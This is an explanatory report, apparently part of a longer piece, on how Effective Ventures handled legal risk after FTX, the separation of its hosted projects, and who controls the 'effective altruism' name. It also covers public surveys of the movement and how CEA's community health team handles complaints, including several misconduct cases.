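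EV's leaders were also wary of sharing legal advice between its British and American charities. Legal privilege, which lets a client keep certain communications with lawyers out of court, covers less in Britain than in the United States, where people sue more readily. The leaders feared that sharing advice could leave them facing American lawsuits with only the narrower British protection. Robinson wrote that some people at EV now think the original advice on privilege was wrong.

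Robinson thinks the restrictions "seriously worsened community sense-making post-FTX", hurt people who worked for EV and reduced trust in prominent figures. When EV's leaders pressed the lawyers for their reasons, they often found the advice too broad. But few people had time to challenge it, and some staff stayed quiet even after the rules changed. Robinson is unsure whether a strict policy was a mistake, since it may have prevented undeserved lawsuits.

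Separate entities would have made it easier for CEA to speak publicly about FTX, but would have helped some individuals less. MacAskill drafted a blog post soon after the collapse, and EV's counsel opposed its publication. He recalled in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) that his personal legal advice was also "very opposed to speaking publicly". An independent CEA could have decided how much legal risk to accept, but its staff would still have known less about FTX than the people whose own lawyers were advising them not to speak.

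### What Robinson thought EV should have done

Looking back, Robinson was struck that he had spent little of his time on FTX itself and most of it finding trustees, hiring executives and writing policies that EV could have put in place years earlier. He calls this backlog a "legal debt". EV had to clear it quickly and at high cost, because outside lawyers cost more than staff lawyers and charge even more at short notice. He advises other organizations to assess their risks before a crisis, learn how legal privilege works where they operate, and choose outside lawyers as carefully as they would choose senior staff.

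He also thinks EV should have hired more people during the crisis, even if recruiting delayed urgent tasks. In early 2023 one person left during a lull, believing EV no longer needed them, and several new problems arrived almost at once. Nobody was clearly in charge of EV's overall communications for most of Robinson's time there, which made the silence worse.

EV's deeper problem was that its projects wanted to take different amounts of risk. Only some gave grants, and some depended on publicity while others avoided both the press and the effective altruism label. EV had never told them how much risk it would accept on their behalf, so the rules it adopted after FTX surprised them and displeased different projects for different reasons. Even a sponsor with excellent lawyers would face this problem, and I expect it to grow with each new kind of project the sponsor takes on.

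Robinson's most disputed lesson was that effective altruist organizations undervalue professional experience compared with intelligence and commitment to the cause, especially in law and finance. One commenter who had believed the same made a spreadsheet of EV's major problems to prove it, but found that outside experts had done worse than insiders about as often as they had done better. Another reader who tried a similar exercise also got mixed results. A third replied that experts who arrive after insiders have created a problem start at a disadvantage, so their record in a crisis doesn't show how they would have done earlier. Robinson answered that he wanted more weight on expertise than EV had given it, and accepted that commitment matters more for some jobs.

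EV now checks the background of anyone who gives or seems likely to give more than $50,000. Robinson approves of the change but doubts that it would have exposed FTX, because the screening tool relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct. He thinks detecting the fraud would have required at least an expert audit of FTX's finances. If charities can't reliably spot the next bad donor, how far the damage spreads matters a great deal.

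### What separation saves, and what it leaves

Suppose five projects each have a 5% chance every year of attracting a claim large enough to destroy their entity, and the claims are independent. If each project has its own entity, the movement loses an average of 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 projects a year. If all five share an entity, any one claim destroys them all. The chance of at least one claim is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, so the average loss is 1.13 projects a year.

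Now suppose all five projects also need the same funder to survive, and that funder has a 5% chance of withdrawing each year.

| Arrangement | Average projects lost in a year | Chance of losing all five |
|---|---|---|
| Separate entities | 0.25 | About 1 in 3 million |
| One shared entity | 1.13 | 23% |
| Separate entities, one funder | 0.49 | 5% |
| One shared entity, one funder | 1.32 | 26% |

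The chance that at least one project faces a ruinous claim is 23% whether the projects share a legal entity or have separate ones, but with separate entities the other projects can carry on. If the projects share a funder, the chance of losing all of them is at least 5% even with separate entities, because the funder's withdrawal would affect every project.

A second donor would do more about that. If each project could survive on either donor alone, and the donors' decisions were independent, both would withdraw in the same year once every 400 years on average. The average loss with separate entities would fall from 0.49 to 0.26 projects, almost as low as with no funding risk.

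These figures overstate the risk to the shared entity because they assume that every claim destroys it. EV repaid all the money it received from FTX in 2022 and survived. A sponsor with good lawyers may prevent some claims, and one with large reserves or a generous donor can survive others. But to match the average loss of separate entities, a shared entity would have to cut each project's yearly risk of causing ruin from 5% to about 1%. Robinson thinks size makes lawsuits more likely, since an organization with more money is a more attractive target and one with more activities gives more people a reason to sue.

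The British charity still got most of its money from Open Philanthropy in the year to June 2025. Effective Ventures listed losing that support among its main risks, and the trustees' plan was to rely on "ample warning". Donors can also fail without doing anything wrong. One reader of Robinson's post argued that FTX's giving would probably have shrunk even if the company had been honest, because cryptocurrency prices were falling, and worried that the movement's exposure to the AI company Anthropic carried a similar risk. Two donors whose wealth comes from the same industry therefore offer less protection than the calculation above suggests.

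### How the projects left

EV's trustees decided in November 2023 to move every project into an independent entity, and announced the decision the next month along with the settlement. Most of the projects wanted to leave. Robinson's other reasons were that separate boards could supervise each project more closely, and that Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, had very little to gain from sharing a legal entity with a research center on AI governance. EV expected the process to take one to two years.

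| Project | Date it left EV |
|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | 31 August 2024 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought, a research group | 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial, the teenagers' fellowship | 11 April 2025 |
| CEA, including EA Funds | No announcement by late November 2026 |

Giving What We Can set up charities in Britain and the United States and planned another in Canada. 80,000 Hours, which announced its departure in May 2025, created two British entities. A nonprofit company runs the website, podcast, job board and advice service, and a registered charity receives donations and owns the intellectual property.

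The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has taken much longer than planned to leave EV. In January 2024 it predicted that it would need 12 to 24 months, because it was EV's largest project and had to set up legal structures, hire staff and sort out visas and intellectual property. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025) gave a target of 1 July 2025. CEA missed that date, and in early 2026 it was aiming to leave in the first half of the year.

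By then CEA was the only project remaining in EV, and a reader asked why it still needed to leave, since other projects' mistakes could no longer hurt it. Zach and Oscar replied that they wanted a structure designed for CEA alone. For example, EV's structure requires a chief executive in each country, while the new structure requires only one in total. That is a reasonable argument about efficiency, but CEA had already gained its main protection against other projects' failures when those projects left.

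CEA probably now operates through its new entities, though the public evidence doesn't prove it. It has its own board and legal entities, and it employs EV's former head of finance and the American charity's former general counsel. One member of its operations staff lists the spin-out as a previous job. But in August 2026 a staff biography on the Effective Ventures website, which may be out of date, still described CEA as a joint project of the two charities, and neither organization appears to have announced that the move is complete. A donor or claimant who needs to know which entity holds a contract or sum of money would have to ask.

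### What independence costs

Open Philanthropy, which funded the projects EV hosted, also helped pay for their separation from EV. It gave EV's British charity $460,000 toward the cost of CEA's departure and made a grant to EV's American charity at the same time, according to its *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024).

The running costs are larger. CEA's operations team grew from 5 people to 16 during 2025 because CEA now needs its own finance, legal and personnel staff. Nine people transferred from EV's operations team, so not all of this growth is duplication. Still, each project that leaves has to hire its own accountants and lawyers or use contractors. Robinson expected this burden to fall hardest on small organizations.

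EV no longer takes new projects, so a founder without a legal entity must look elsewhere for a sponsor. Robinson thinks there is real demand for another sponsor and that someone should build one from scratch, perhaps without EV's parallel boards and chief executives. A sponsor would make most sense for small projects with similar attitudes to risk. Projects could leave once they were large enough to endanger the others or to have much to lose themselves. EV instead kept its biggest projects for more than a decade while adding new ones.

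### The people who remain in common

Legal separation doesn't stop the same people from governing several organizations. When 80,000 Hours left EV, its two new boards both included Anna Weldon, who was then CEA's chief operating officer and had previously served on an EV board. The boards' other members included an Open Philanthropy staff member, Longview Philanthropy's chief operating officer, and EV's general counsel, who was about to move to CEA.

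EV's own boards have similar ties. The British board includes Eli Rose, who works on grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Lincoln Quirk, a technology entrepreneur, sits on both the British and American boards. The Effective Ventures website lists Robinson, who also runs CEA, as a board member and chief executive of the American charity. He had tried to hand over the job at the American charity, but a long search found nobody with enough experience and knowledge of the movement. In 2024 he said he would withdraw from decisions where his two roles conflicted, such as the terms of CEA's departure from EV.

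Sharing a trustee is much less dangerous than sharing a legal entity, because it doesn't normally make one charity liable for another's debts. Shared trustees matter most in a crisis. If the next scandal involved a major funder, its employees might have to withdraw from discussions at several charities on the same day, as Beckstead and MacAskill did at EV. People who know the same things and trust the same colleagues may also miss the same warning signs.

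CEA's new board is more clearly separate from EV and Coefficient Giving. CEA lists no current EV trustee or Coefficient Giving employee among its members. The chair, Stien van der Ploeg, is executive director of Animal Charity Evaluators. The other members are Jacob Eliosoff, a programmer who has worked in finance and cryptocurrency, and Andrés Jiménez Zorrilla, a co-founder of the Shrimp Welfare Project.

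All three members of CEA's board have led an animal welfare organization or served on the board of one, and CEA runs the Animal Welfare Fund, which raised $9.9 million in 2025. If the fund considered a grant to a charity connected with one of them, that member would need to withdraw, leaving two people to decide any question about the grant that reached the board. Robinson had warned that small boards struggle when a member has to withdraw, and in 2024 he planned for CEA's board to have five members.

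Suitable trustees may be hard to find, because they need to know the movement well enough to judge its trade-offs, and the people who do are likely to work for, fund or advise the organizations they would oversee. The breakup of Effective Ventures also increased the demand for trustees, because every project that once shared its board now needs a separate one.

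## Who controls the name and reputation of effective altruism

Moving a project into its own legal entity doesn't give it a separate reputation. A steward could try to protect the movement's reputation, but many members misunderstand what power CEA has to do so.

Nobody owns the phrase "effective altruism", though Effective Ventures (EV) owns a handful of trademarks that contain it. Everyone who uses the label shares its reputation, and any of them can damage it. Part of the confusion over who controls the name comes from treating the phrase, the trademarks and the reputation as one thing.

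### The phrase and the trademarks

In *Who owns "Effective Altruism"?*, River (2023) wrote that a couple of effective altruists had said CEA held the trademark on "effective altruism". River searched the American trademark database and found "Centre for Effective Altruism" and "Effective Altruism Global", but not the phrase itself. Oscar Howie, now CEA's chief of staff, replied the same day that neither CEA nor EV owned the phrase or intended to control other people's use of it. He said they did own the two longer names and the logo, a lightbulb with a heart in it, and that CEA considered itself "among the stewards of the EA brand, but not its owner."

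American trademark records support him:

| Mark | Owner | Filed | Status | Main services covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Centre for Effective Altruism" | EV's American charity | October 2020 | Registered November 2022 | Classes, conferences, fundraising, grants |
| "Effective Altruism Global" | EV's American charity | December 2020 | Registered November 2021 | Educational conferences |
| A design, probably the heart-lightbulb | EV's American charity | December 2020 | Registered November 2021 | Conferences, fundraising |
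| A design without words | EV's British charity | July 2025 | Pending | Grants, events, publishing, online forums |

The other marks that Effective Ventures holds in America include the names of Giving What We Can and the Forethought Foundation. The remaining five that it lists for its British charity are either designs or versions of its own name. None of these marks covers "effective altruism" alone.

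The 2025 application covers "public awareness campaigns relating to philanthropy and altruism", but it is for a design without words, so it cannot give its owner exclusive rights to the movement's name. According to the trademark listing *Serial #79431086*, the American trademark office issued a refusal in March 2026, though not a final one.

A trademark lets its owner stop others from offering similar services under a confusingly similar name. EV could probably object to a rival conference called "Effective Altruism Global", but not to a student club for effective altruists or a critical book about them. American law can also protect unregistered names, so a search of the register can't show that a name is unprotected. But the law generally gives nobody exclusive rights to the ordinary name of a subject, and EV's registration for EA Global uses the term as the name of a subject, in the phrase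 "in the field of effective altruism".

A project that believes CEA owns the phrase may give up a name it has the right to use. *In what sense does EA have something like a leadership?*, a post on the Forum, lists the supposed trademark among CEA's sources of power and adds that CEA sometimes uses it to pressure other projects, though the author admitted having only a few anecdotes about this.

### What CEA can control without owning the phrase

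CEA runs effectivealtruism.org, an obvious place for a newcomer or a reporter to look for an official account of the movement. It decides who may attend EA Global and who may post on the Forum, and it can publicly disavow someone. Howie said that CEA had, in rare instances, tried to stop people from identifying themselves with EA while acting against its principles, but that it did not generally do this to members acting in good faith.

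CEA has been relaxed about the logo, even though it is a trademark. According to a reply to *Does Effective Altruism have a graphic standards brand style*, many groups used the lightbulb in some form, and the movement had no common graphic standards. CEA had a style guide for its website that anyone was welcome to follow. This suits a movement of volunteers, but it also means that the public can learn very little from the logo on a poster about who is responsible for the poster.

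These powers work best on people who want something from CEA, such as a chance to speak at its conferences. A swindler raising money from strangers can ignore a conference ban.

### Intentional Insights

In 2016 CEA used most of these powers against Intentional Insights, a small American nonprofit. Gleb Tsipursky and his wife had started it in January 2014 to market rational thinking, as he explained in *Intentional Insights and the Effective Altruism Movement*, where he also asked readers for their reservations. He wrote about effective giving for outlets such as *Time* and the *Huffington Post*.

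In the open letter *Concerns with Intentional Insights*, Kaufman, Lewis and colleagues set out the case against the group. The group's promotional documents listed effective altruist organizations as "active collaborations", sometimes after contact as slight as an answer to a question about web traffic. Tsipursky's paid contractors praised his posts on the Forum and LessWrong, and his book on Amazon, without disclosing their connection to him. He expected contractors to volunteer at least two hours for every paid hour.

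The group had also exaggerated its results. According to one document, Tsipursky's articles for The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes effective giving, regularly reached more than 5,000 people, at least 12 percent of whom donated. That would be about 600 donations per article. The charity estimated that the articles had led to two or three donations in total.

Tsipursky answered that his contractors were sincere supporters and some had donated part of their wages. Kaufman and colleagues accepted there was evidence of real support. They also cleared the group of some earlier accusations, including one based on an error in a tool for counting Twitter followers.

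CEA responded in *Setting Community Norms and Values* (MacAskill, 2016) that it did not consider Intentional Insights a representative of EA, would not give it a platform at EA Global or EAGx, and would encourage local groups not to host it. CEA also asked Intentional Insights not to use the logos or images of CEA or Giving What We Can.

Within four days, Tsipursky reported that he had removed references to CEA and Giving What We Can from his documents. Giving What We Can's director had privately asked him in May to stop claiming its support, but its name was still there in mid-October. Public disavowal, on top of the open letter, got the names removed within days, after the private request had failed for five months. CEA did this without a registered trademark, as EV's American charity didn't file its first trademark application until four years later. But Tsipursky gave up only the two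 organizations' names and could still call his work effective altruism.

CEA had also discussed banning Tsipursky from the Forum for three months. MacAskill thought his conduct easily justified a ban, but feared that imposing one would be overreach because the Forum seemed to him to belong to the community. He wrote that CEA did not have the legitimacy to do so and that, "unfortunately, neither does anyone else." A commenter quoted him as saying that CEA "run[s]" the Forum and objected that volunteers maintained and moderated it. The post now says that CEA helps to run it.

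Fairness was also in question. MacAskill disclosed that two of the letter's authors were donors to CEA and that a third worked there but had written the letter in his own time. One of the donors was married to another CEA employee. These ties don't make the evidence wrong, but they show how hard it is for a small movement to find a judge who doesn't know the accusers.

MacAskill wanted a written set of principles and a community panel to assess serious violations and make recommendations. He worried that bad conduct would become more common as EA grew, and that "effective altruism" might come to mean any attempt to do good that made a passing reference to data. The existing process also took volunteers hundreds of hours. One reply argued that this was weak evidence against informal methods. The commenter thought that for every person like Tsipursky, many more had stopped after someone spoke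 to them privately, and nobody had counted them. Public condemnation might drive away a well-meaning but incompetent organizer and their friends, and the movement could lose a whole city or country as a result.

Another commenter worried about one of the abuses on MacAskill's list, using the term to justify work that EA reasoning "clearly" wouldn't support. Effective altruists often disagree about what their reasoning supports, so a panel that policed the label on those grounds could easily mistake an informed dissenter for someone who refuses to listen. The charges against Intentional Insights avoided that problem because undisclosed payments and false claims of endorsement are wrong whatever anyone thinks about the best way to do good. CEA can defend objecting to deception much more easily than judging whether someone's work is really effective altruism.

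### Reputation as a shared resource

Most of the damage to EA's reputation has come from people whose claim to the label nobody disputed at the time, so controlling who uses the name would not have prevented it. Suppose a controversial decision is worth $200,000 to one organization but costs each of twenty organizations, including that one, $50,000 in lost donations and applicants. The twenty together lose $1 million, but the organization making the decision still gains $150,000. Even an unselfish organization might go ahead, because it may not notice the losses to the other nineteen.

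The fundraising platform Manifund recently decided to hire Caroline Ellison, who ran Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, and pleaded guilty to fraud. Manifund may have had good reasons to give her a second chance. But Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a hostile opinion piece about the whole movement, used her photograph as an illustration. Any benefit from her work goes mainly to Manifund, while charities that had no say in the decision share the bad publicity.

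By contrast, whoever works to repair the movement's reputation gets only a small part of the benefit. People can also drop the label and keep much of what they gained from the movement, such as their training, friends and funding. CEA made fun of this in *For immediate release* (2025), an April Fools' announcement in which it pretends to disown effective altruism. A spokesperson boasts of keeping "all the benefits of a community" without having to help build its future.

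The joke is a little unfair to people who have left because they no longer agree with the movement, but even sincere departures harm its name. If successful people stop calling themselves effective altruists and critics keep applying the term to anyone involved in a scandal, the label will look worse than the people it once covered. Leaving also doesn't reliably protect the people who leave. eNCA illustrated its November 2026 story about EA with a photograph of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, while noting that he now denies any link to the movement.

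*3 thoughts on effective altruist comms* (Masley, 2026) proposes separating EA's ideas from the people who hold them. Masley likes to talk about the philosophers Quine and Putnam, but can't promise that everyone who enjoys them is professional or safe, and he wants to promote EA's ideas on the same terms. If the public accepted this separation, one organization's misconduct would damage the reputations of the others much less. But EA, unlike Quine's readership, has a shared funder, forum and conference series, which gives outsiders some reason to judge its members together.

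### Proposals to change the names

CEA could reduce one source of confusion by changing its name. Kaleem (2023), in *Two things that I think could make the community better*, argued that "The Centre for Effective Altruism" sounds like the movement's headquarters. Even people closely involved in EA told him they thought CEA had authority over who could start a university or national group. Kaleem worked for EV's operations team and had been a contractor for CEA, but he described his evidence as anecdotal.

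CEA's leaders had disclaimed this kind of authority. Joan Gass, a former managing director, called CEA "one organization helping to grow and support the EA community". Kaleem thought CEA was still benefiting, perhaps unintentionally, because it could look like the authority when it coordinated groups and deny responsibility for the movement at other times. He wrote that repeated explanations might help, but a new name would correct the mistake at its source. Another Forum user, Grumpy Squid, wrote in *Grumpy Squid's quick takes* that a more fitting name would also show other people that the movement had a gap they could fill.

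Dalton, Hutchinson and Zabel (2023), in *Suggest candidates for CEA's next Executive Director*, listed "Changing CEA's name" among the changes they would be open to from a new leader. Robinson got the job and kept the name. This fits his strategy, since CEA wants to take more responsibility for the movement and benefits from sounding central. But it makes Kaleem's concern more pressing. In 2023 CEA said it didn't want the role its name suggested, whereas the name now suggests a mandate to lead that CEA's board has claimed and the wider movement has never voted on.

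The EA Forum has a similar problem. Anyone can write there, but a reader who finds an offensive post on a site called the Effective Altruism Forum may assume that it represents the movement. As a joke, the Forum's team once announced a new name in *It's "The EA-Adjacent Forum" now*. The team said it couldn't credit everyone who had suggested the change, because some of them preferred not to associate so closely with EA. Actually renaming the site would make it clearer that posts represent only their authors' views, but newcomers searching for effective altruism might have more trouble finding it.

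Some people would go further and rename the movement. *Thoughts on EA Rebranding* says that "effective altruism" sounds like a criticism of all other altruists, and contrasts the hostile press EA receives with the respect shown to Melinda Gates for similar work. *Some quick notes on "effective altruism"* argues that the term makes it hard to agree with the ideas without taking on an identity.

These complaints may be right, but nobody can act on them. CEA's board could rename CEA, but if it announced a new name for the movement, people who preferred the old one would probably keep using it, as a commenter on *Why I prefer Effective Altruism to Global Priorities* pointed out. Critics would keep using it too. The movement could then have two names and a new argument about which groups belonged under each.

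### CEA's attempt to improve the brand

Since 2025, CEA has made EA's brand one of its main priorities. It wanted to improve how important outside audiences saw and understood EA, build a network of spokespeople, and reach the public through its own media. Recruiting staff was the hardest part. Zach and Oscar report that the communications team began 2025 with one full-time member, aimed for seven, and finished with three, after five hires and three departures.

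They give several reasons why hiring was hard. Few people have both communications skills and a good knowledge of EA, and other organizations compete for them. Some experienced candidates didn't want to build a new department from almost nothing. Others worried about the damaged brand, which the new hires were supposed to improve. CEA raised its pay for senior roles in response.

The small team had to cut back on the work that most resembles stewardship. It gave up on systematically improving other organizations' communications, though it advised the Shrimp Welfare Project on an appearance on *The Daily Show*. It also limited its work with spokespeople because this took more coordination than it could manage. The work it completed was mostly for CEA's own channels. It redesigned effectivealtruism.org and launched a campaign of personal stories called EA Stories, and its social media following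 grew by 15 percent.

CEA itself thinks none of this is likely to have measurably changed what the public knows or thinks about EA. Zach and Oscar were more confident about morale inside the movement. They wrote that the free-rider problem seemed to be shrinking, partly because more people wanted to work with CEA on communications than it could handle. That demand shows that fewer people are embarrassed by the connection, but people may seek CEA's help with publicity without contributing much themselves. Better evidence, though only one case, is a job candidate who had kept EA off her résumé but changed her mind and applied to CEA after reading the April Fools' post.

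Political attacks on EA in autumn 2026 have since brought CEA press coverage that reaches a larger audience than its own channels could. Robinson told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by eNCA, that the scrutiny was a chance to open up because "people are curious to learn about us now." He also said that EA's ideas are strange enough for people to sincerely misinterpret them. EA still has no official spokesperson, so the head of an organization named after the movement is an obvious person for reporters to call.

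### What the public thinks

Very few Americans have heard of effective altruism. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) reports a survey of about 5,600 American adults that Rethink Priorities, a research group, ran between February and April 2025. Twelve percent said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8 percent said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. Only 1 to 2 percent showed some knowledge of effective altruism when they had to explain it in their own words. Fewer than 1 percent met a stricter standard, which required them to state a core idea clearly or name someone associated with the movement.

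Of those who knew about EA, 65 to 70 percent had a positive view of it and 20 to 28 percent had a negative one, depending on how strictly the researchers defined knowing about it. The survey's first wave, which Rethink Priorities ran with 4,890 adults between July and September 2024, was less favorable under the stricter definition. *Pulse 2024* reports that 51 percent of that group had a positive view and 38 percent had a negative one.

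The groups are too small to show that this apparent recovery of at least 14 percentage points in well under a year is real. One percent of 5,600 is 56 people, and in a random sample of that size, a result near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The difference between two such samples is even less certain. Jamie E and Moss tested for a change in attitudes and found no reliable one.

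FTX still affects these opinions. Under the stricter standard, people who had heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who hadn't. This doesn't prove that learning about FTX would turn EA's admirers against it, because some critics may have heard of EA only through the scandal. Twenty percent of respondents said they had heard of Bankman-Fried, at least ten times the share who could explain EA. The share who had heard of him had fallen by two points since 2024, so EA's reputation may partly recover over time without any help from CEA.

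Jamie E and Moss also gave people who had never heard of EA a short description that mentioned evidence, cost-effective charities, global poverty, factory farming and AI. Fifty-seven percent responded positively and 7 percent negatively, slightly less favorable than in 2024. Democrats liked the description more than Republicans did (67 percent to 50 percent). The description left out the scandals and quarrels, so the responses measure the appeal of the ideas rather than of the movement as people usually encounter it in the news.

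The second wave also came too early to show whether CEA's campaign worked, since the interviews took place around the time CEA published its strategy. It can serve as a baseline for later surveys, including any that measure the effect of the 2026 attacks. In October 2026 Singer cited *The Economist* for the claim that most people familiar with EA's tenets support EA. This is consistent with the 2025 results, but he gave no figures.

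National surveys may not be the best test of CEA's communications work. Journalists, officials, donors and students at a few universities matter far more to EA than the average adult, and a national sample includes too few of them to detect a change among them. Awareness was higher among people who had attended highly ranked universities, where EA has recruited heavily. To measure its progress, CEA would need to survey these audiences separately and repeat the same questions after a year or two.

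## How complaints and bad actors are handled

MacAskill thought dealing with people who behave badly was one of the two best reasons for a movement to have a center. Nobody in effective altruism takes responsibility for the whole movement, but in *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* he named CEA's community health team as a partial exception. The team's record gives his argument some support, though the team has done worst with complaints that involve the people closest to it.

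### How the team handles a complaint

Anyone can report a problem or just ask for advice. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Contact our team* page asks people to have a "low bar" for sending information, even if they doubt it calls for action, and offers an anonymous form.

The person who reports a problem to the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) community health team mostly decides who else learns of it. They can keep it from the rest of the team or from the accused, or ask for no action unless someone else complains too. The *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) sets some limits. If someone is in serious danger, the team may act against the wishes of the person who reported the problem, which it had done once since 2015. It may also have to tell Effective Ventures (EV), CEA's legal host, about serious misconduct by anyone associated with EA, or about harassment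 of EV staff. EV might then discipline an employee even if the person who complained didn't want that.

The policy includes a workaround for people who don't want to set off a personnel process. They can use a throwaway address to email the team's assistant a list of names, including a few decoys. The assistant tells them which of those people work for EV, and they can then decide whether to say more. This workaround is considerate, but a team outside EV would seldom need it.

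In *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community* (2022), Julia Wise, a former social worker who now leads the team, explained how it checks facts. If the person complaining agrees, she shares their account with the accused and asks what the accused would add. The two usually agree on the basic events but interpret them differently. Sometimes both end up apologizing, and sometimes Wise never finds out what happened.

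Wise often doesn't have permission to ask the accused person about a complaint. She describes a man she calls Steve, a composite of several real cases. His former partner found him intimidating during an argument. People in a city where he used to live called him pushy, and one said he had pressured them to let him stay in their house. None of them wanted him to know they had spoken. When Steve applied to attend EA Global, Wise turned him down and couldn't tell him why. She admits that this is unfair if the reports are wrong. Some universities would break a confidence to protect others, but Wise won't, because she thinks people would stop coming to her if she did.

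The team can talk to someone about their behavior, bar them from CEA's events, warn group organizers and employers, or advise against giving them certain roles. Very rarely, it warns the public. It can't make anyone give evidence, and local groups and other organizations can ignore its advice. It also can't easily defend its decisions. In a comment on *Notes on an investigation*, a member of the team wrote that they sometimes see inaccurate accounts of a case and can't correct them.

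Wise published short summaries of every case of interpersonal harm that the team handled over a twelve-month period, roughly 2021. She counted 19, though her list has 20 entries. The team barred two people from at least one CEA conference, and Wise and other moderators removed a third from an EA Facebook group. Three cases involved advice to funders about grants. In three others, Wise looked into accusations or a confession of bad behavior toward a partner and took no action.

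One person reported a sexual assault from years earlier but didn't want the attacker named or removed from the community. Wise met the attacker and said she would warn others if it happened again, which was all she had permission to do.

She thought the year was fairly typical and the number unsurprising for a community of thousands. The number includes only what people chose to tell the team, so it can't show whether misconduct is more or less common in EA than elsewhere.

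### Why it helps to pool reports

Suppose one member in a hundred repeatedly mistreats people. Each group that such a person joins has a 50% chance of receiving a complaint about them. For everyone else the chance is 2%, because of misunderstandings and false reports. An organizer who receives one complaint should think there is about a 20% chance that the person is a repeat offender, which is hardly enough for a ban. If a second group independently receives a complaint about the same person, the chance rises to 86%, and a complaint to a third group takes it above 99%.

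Three organizers who never share information would each stop at 20%, and the offender could move on to a fourth group. *Contact people for the EA community* similarly describes three incidents that look minor until one person knows about all of them.

The calculation fails if the second complaint is only a retelling of the first. In one of Wise's cases, a grantmaker heard a vague report of misconduct by someone in its field. She traced the report to its source, found that the original concern was less serious than the report made it sound, and told the grantmaker so with the source's permission. If nobody traces rumors, pooling complaints could make an innocent person look like a repeat offender.

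This is a strong argument for keeping the records in one place, but a charity separate from CEA could keep them. CEA could then bar people from its conferences on that charity's advice, much as local groups and funders already act on the team's advice.

### When the accused is close to the team

In February 2023, seven women connected to EA told TIME that they had experienced harassment, coercion or sexual assault in the community (Alter, *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better*, 2023). One said that an influential man who steered promising students toward sought-after jobs had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview. She was surprised to find that she would be staying in his home, and by her account he made an explicit sexual remark when she arrived.

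The article didn't name the man, but Wise told EV's boards that he was Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had joined the board of EV's British charity in 2020. He resigned on 11 February, according to a statement by the remaining trustees, including Zabel and Beckstead.

The woman told Wise about the incident in 2021. Wise spoke to Cotton-Barratt and alerted several of his colleagues. He apologized, and the woman thanked Wise for her help. Wise also learned of other situations, one from a third party, one by asking a woman on a hunch, and one from Cotton-Barratt himself. The case for a center depends on information being pooled like this. But Wise was Cotton-Barratt's friend, he was a trustee of the charity that hosted her team, and the full boards heard nothing until the article came out.

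The people Wise had told about some of her concerns included two board members, her manager Nicole Ross and the philosopher Toby Ord. She approached Ord as Cotton-Barratt's colleague at an Oxford research institute rather than as a trustee. When a reader asked whether anyone would have investigated without the TIME article, Wise replied that she hoped she would eventually have told the board, "but it's possible I wouldn't have recognized this."

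EV's boards hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate Cotton-Barratt and the team. Effective Ventures' *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*, published a year later, reported that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger and less influential women, in some cases after Wise had told him that such behavior was inappropriate. The boards banned him from EV's activities for two years from his resignation and required him to complete training on sexual misconduct before returning. He called the overall impression "broadly accurate", although one finding confused him, and said he deeply regretted his actions.

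The boards also concluded that the team had made important mistakes, though not deliberately:

- It had no policy for handing a case to a colleague when the caseworker was a friend of the accused.
- It had no clear rule for when to tell the boards.
- Few people could check Wise's decisions, and Ross had only part of the information.
- The team did too little to get more information from at least one of the women.

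The boards found no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise, and they decided against firing or suspending anyone. Still, she had handled a complaint about a friend, who was also one of her employer's trustees, largely on her own. That is hard to defend even if she judged it impartially.

EV published as much as it did partly because its projects were about to leave and set their own policies without access to the full report, which only the boards and their lawyers had seen. Separate legal entities protect projects from one another's debts, but they also make it harder for projects to share what they learn about a dangerous person.

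Some readers thought the public reaction to Cotton-Barratt was too harsh. Two women wrote anonymously that they no longer felt safe speaking up, and one said she would now never report anything to the team. Others thought the team had been far too lenient. Both groups could be right about what discourages reports, since some people stay silent because they fear causing a public scandal and others because they expect nothing to happen.

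In a later case, in November 2024, a CEA employee wrote a document describing a colleague's rape, which was unrelated to CEA, and speculating about her mental health. He sent it to several people, including the chief executive. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, the colleague, Fran (2026), writes that she found out only because a recipient told her informally. She contacted the community health team. As she understands it, the team tried to step in, and CEA told it to stay out of a personnel matter.

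About nine months after the document went out, Fran filed a formal complaint. An outside lawyer concluded that she had suffered harassment, but CEA expected her to keep working in the same office as the man responsible. She resigned and appealed to the board. A second outside investigator found that the document was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. By the time the appeal ended, the man had left. The chief executive apologized to Fran, and CEA agreed to a settlement that allowed her to write about what had happened.

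CEA had some reason to treat the document as a confidential personnel matter, because its author was also raising complaints about work. But according to Fran, CEA kept the team out of a matter in which its own failure to act was in question. The team couldn't overrule CEA and had no authority of its own to pursue the matter further.

### The warnings about Bankman-Fried

Several senior employees left Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2018 after a dispute over how he ran it. In March 2023 TIME reported that some of them had warned prominent effective altruists, including MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, that he was untrustworthy. The warnings did not describe the later fraud at FTX.

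EV never published the details of Mintz's investigation into what its people had known, so outsiders can't fully establish who passed on the warnings or how seriously each person took them.

Even a well-informed community health team could not have stopped the fraud, because barring Bankman-Fried from conferences would not have protected FTX's customers. A shared record of the Alameda dispute might have made EA's leaders slower to celebrate him or rely on his money. But his foundation helped fund CEA, so anyone there who weighed that record in 2022 would have had a conflict of interest.

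### Attempts to make the team more independent

In 2023 the Community Health team considered leaving the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Effective Ventures or both. The main trade-off, according to CEA's 2023 update *Community Health & Special Projects*, was that leaving might bring useful independence but make some coordination harder.

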